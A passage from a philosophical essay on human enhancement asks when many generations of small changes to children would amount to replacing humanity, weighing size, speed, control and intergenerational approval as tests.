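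The defences mostly lead to similar conclusions about disease and contentment but differ on memory. The condition in the last row is hard to meet. If most employers came to expect a doubled memory, parents who disliked the idea would have to choose it for their children anyway or see them fall behind. To keep the choice open, a government would have to ensure that people without the enhancement could still earn a living and be heard.

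### A thousand generations

Suppose people alter their children slightly in every generation for a thousand generations, or about 25,000 years. Each generation keeps 99.9 per cent of its parents' characteristics and never restores the ones it gives up. The share of our characteristics that remains after *n* generations is 0.999 to the power of *n*, which is about 90 per cent after a hundred generations and 37 per cent after a thousand. The last generation has lost most of our characteristics, even though every child had parents who loved and resembled her.

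One could say that replacement begins when the change becomes large enough. If the limit is one half, people cross it at generation 693. But generation 693 shares 99.9 per cent of its characteristics with generation 692, and a family living through the change would not notice it. The whole change is still real without a sharp boundary, just as day and night differ even though dusk is gradual. Fukuyama warned that the transhumanist project is dangerous partly because it looks so reasonable in small increments, and he is right that we can't judge a series of changes by looking only at the individual steps. But a long series of small improvements could also leave people much kinder than we are, and the size of that change would be no objection to it.

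Speed seems a more promising way to tell change from replacement, though it isn't enough by itself. If people made the entire change at once, parents would share only 37 per cent of their characteristics with their children and might not understand them. People would also have much less chance to correct mistakes. In the slow version, generation 40 could notice that its children were sleeping badly and undo what generation 39 had done. But children from a remote village who grow up in a distant city may differ enormously from their parents and still be their parents' children. And a landlord who lets one cottage a year to outsiders, and never to a local family, can slowly replace a whole village.

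This suggests that what matters is who controls the change. If a company chose every alteration in the slow chain and made each generation slightly more obedient, the size and speed of the changes would be the same as before, but by the end the company would have replaced people who could refuse with people who can't. The same result could come about without anyone choosing it, if parents in each generation felt forced to make their children more compliant because employers preferred compliant workers.

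Nina Panickssery's requirement that each generation approve of the next is also not enough, because each change may alter the judgment people use to assess the following one. If a man sets his watch each morning by a clock that he set from the watch the night before, the two will always agree, even though a small error can grow for years. In the same way, a thousand generations could approve every step towards a society that enjoyed cruelty. To notice the drift, people would need to compare themselves with something outside the chain, such as old books or living communities that had declined the changes. People who accept an enhancement therefore benefit from protecting those who refuse it.

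On this account, replacement begins when one generation takes away the next generation's ability to understand and reject what it has received, or leaves those who reject it unable to raise children of their own. Either could happen in a single small step. There could also be 25,000 years of enormous change without either happening, and the thousandth generation would still be our descendants, however odd we might find them.

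The ability to understand and reject an inheritance is a condition for handing values on, not a test of who matters, so it isn't the new essence a critic may take it to be. A baby can't yet reject an inheritance and a woman with advanced dementia no longer can, but both belong to the practice because other people care for them within it, and neither has to earn protection. The condition also doesn't depend on biology. If some families in generation 600 raised artificial children who could love, argue and say no, a humanist who doesn't rely on a fixed human essence would have no reason to disown them, though she would have good reason to object if they grew up and left no room for human families.
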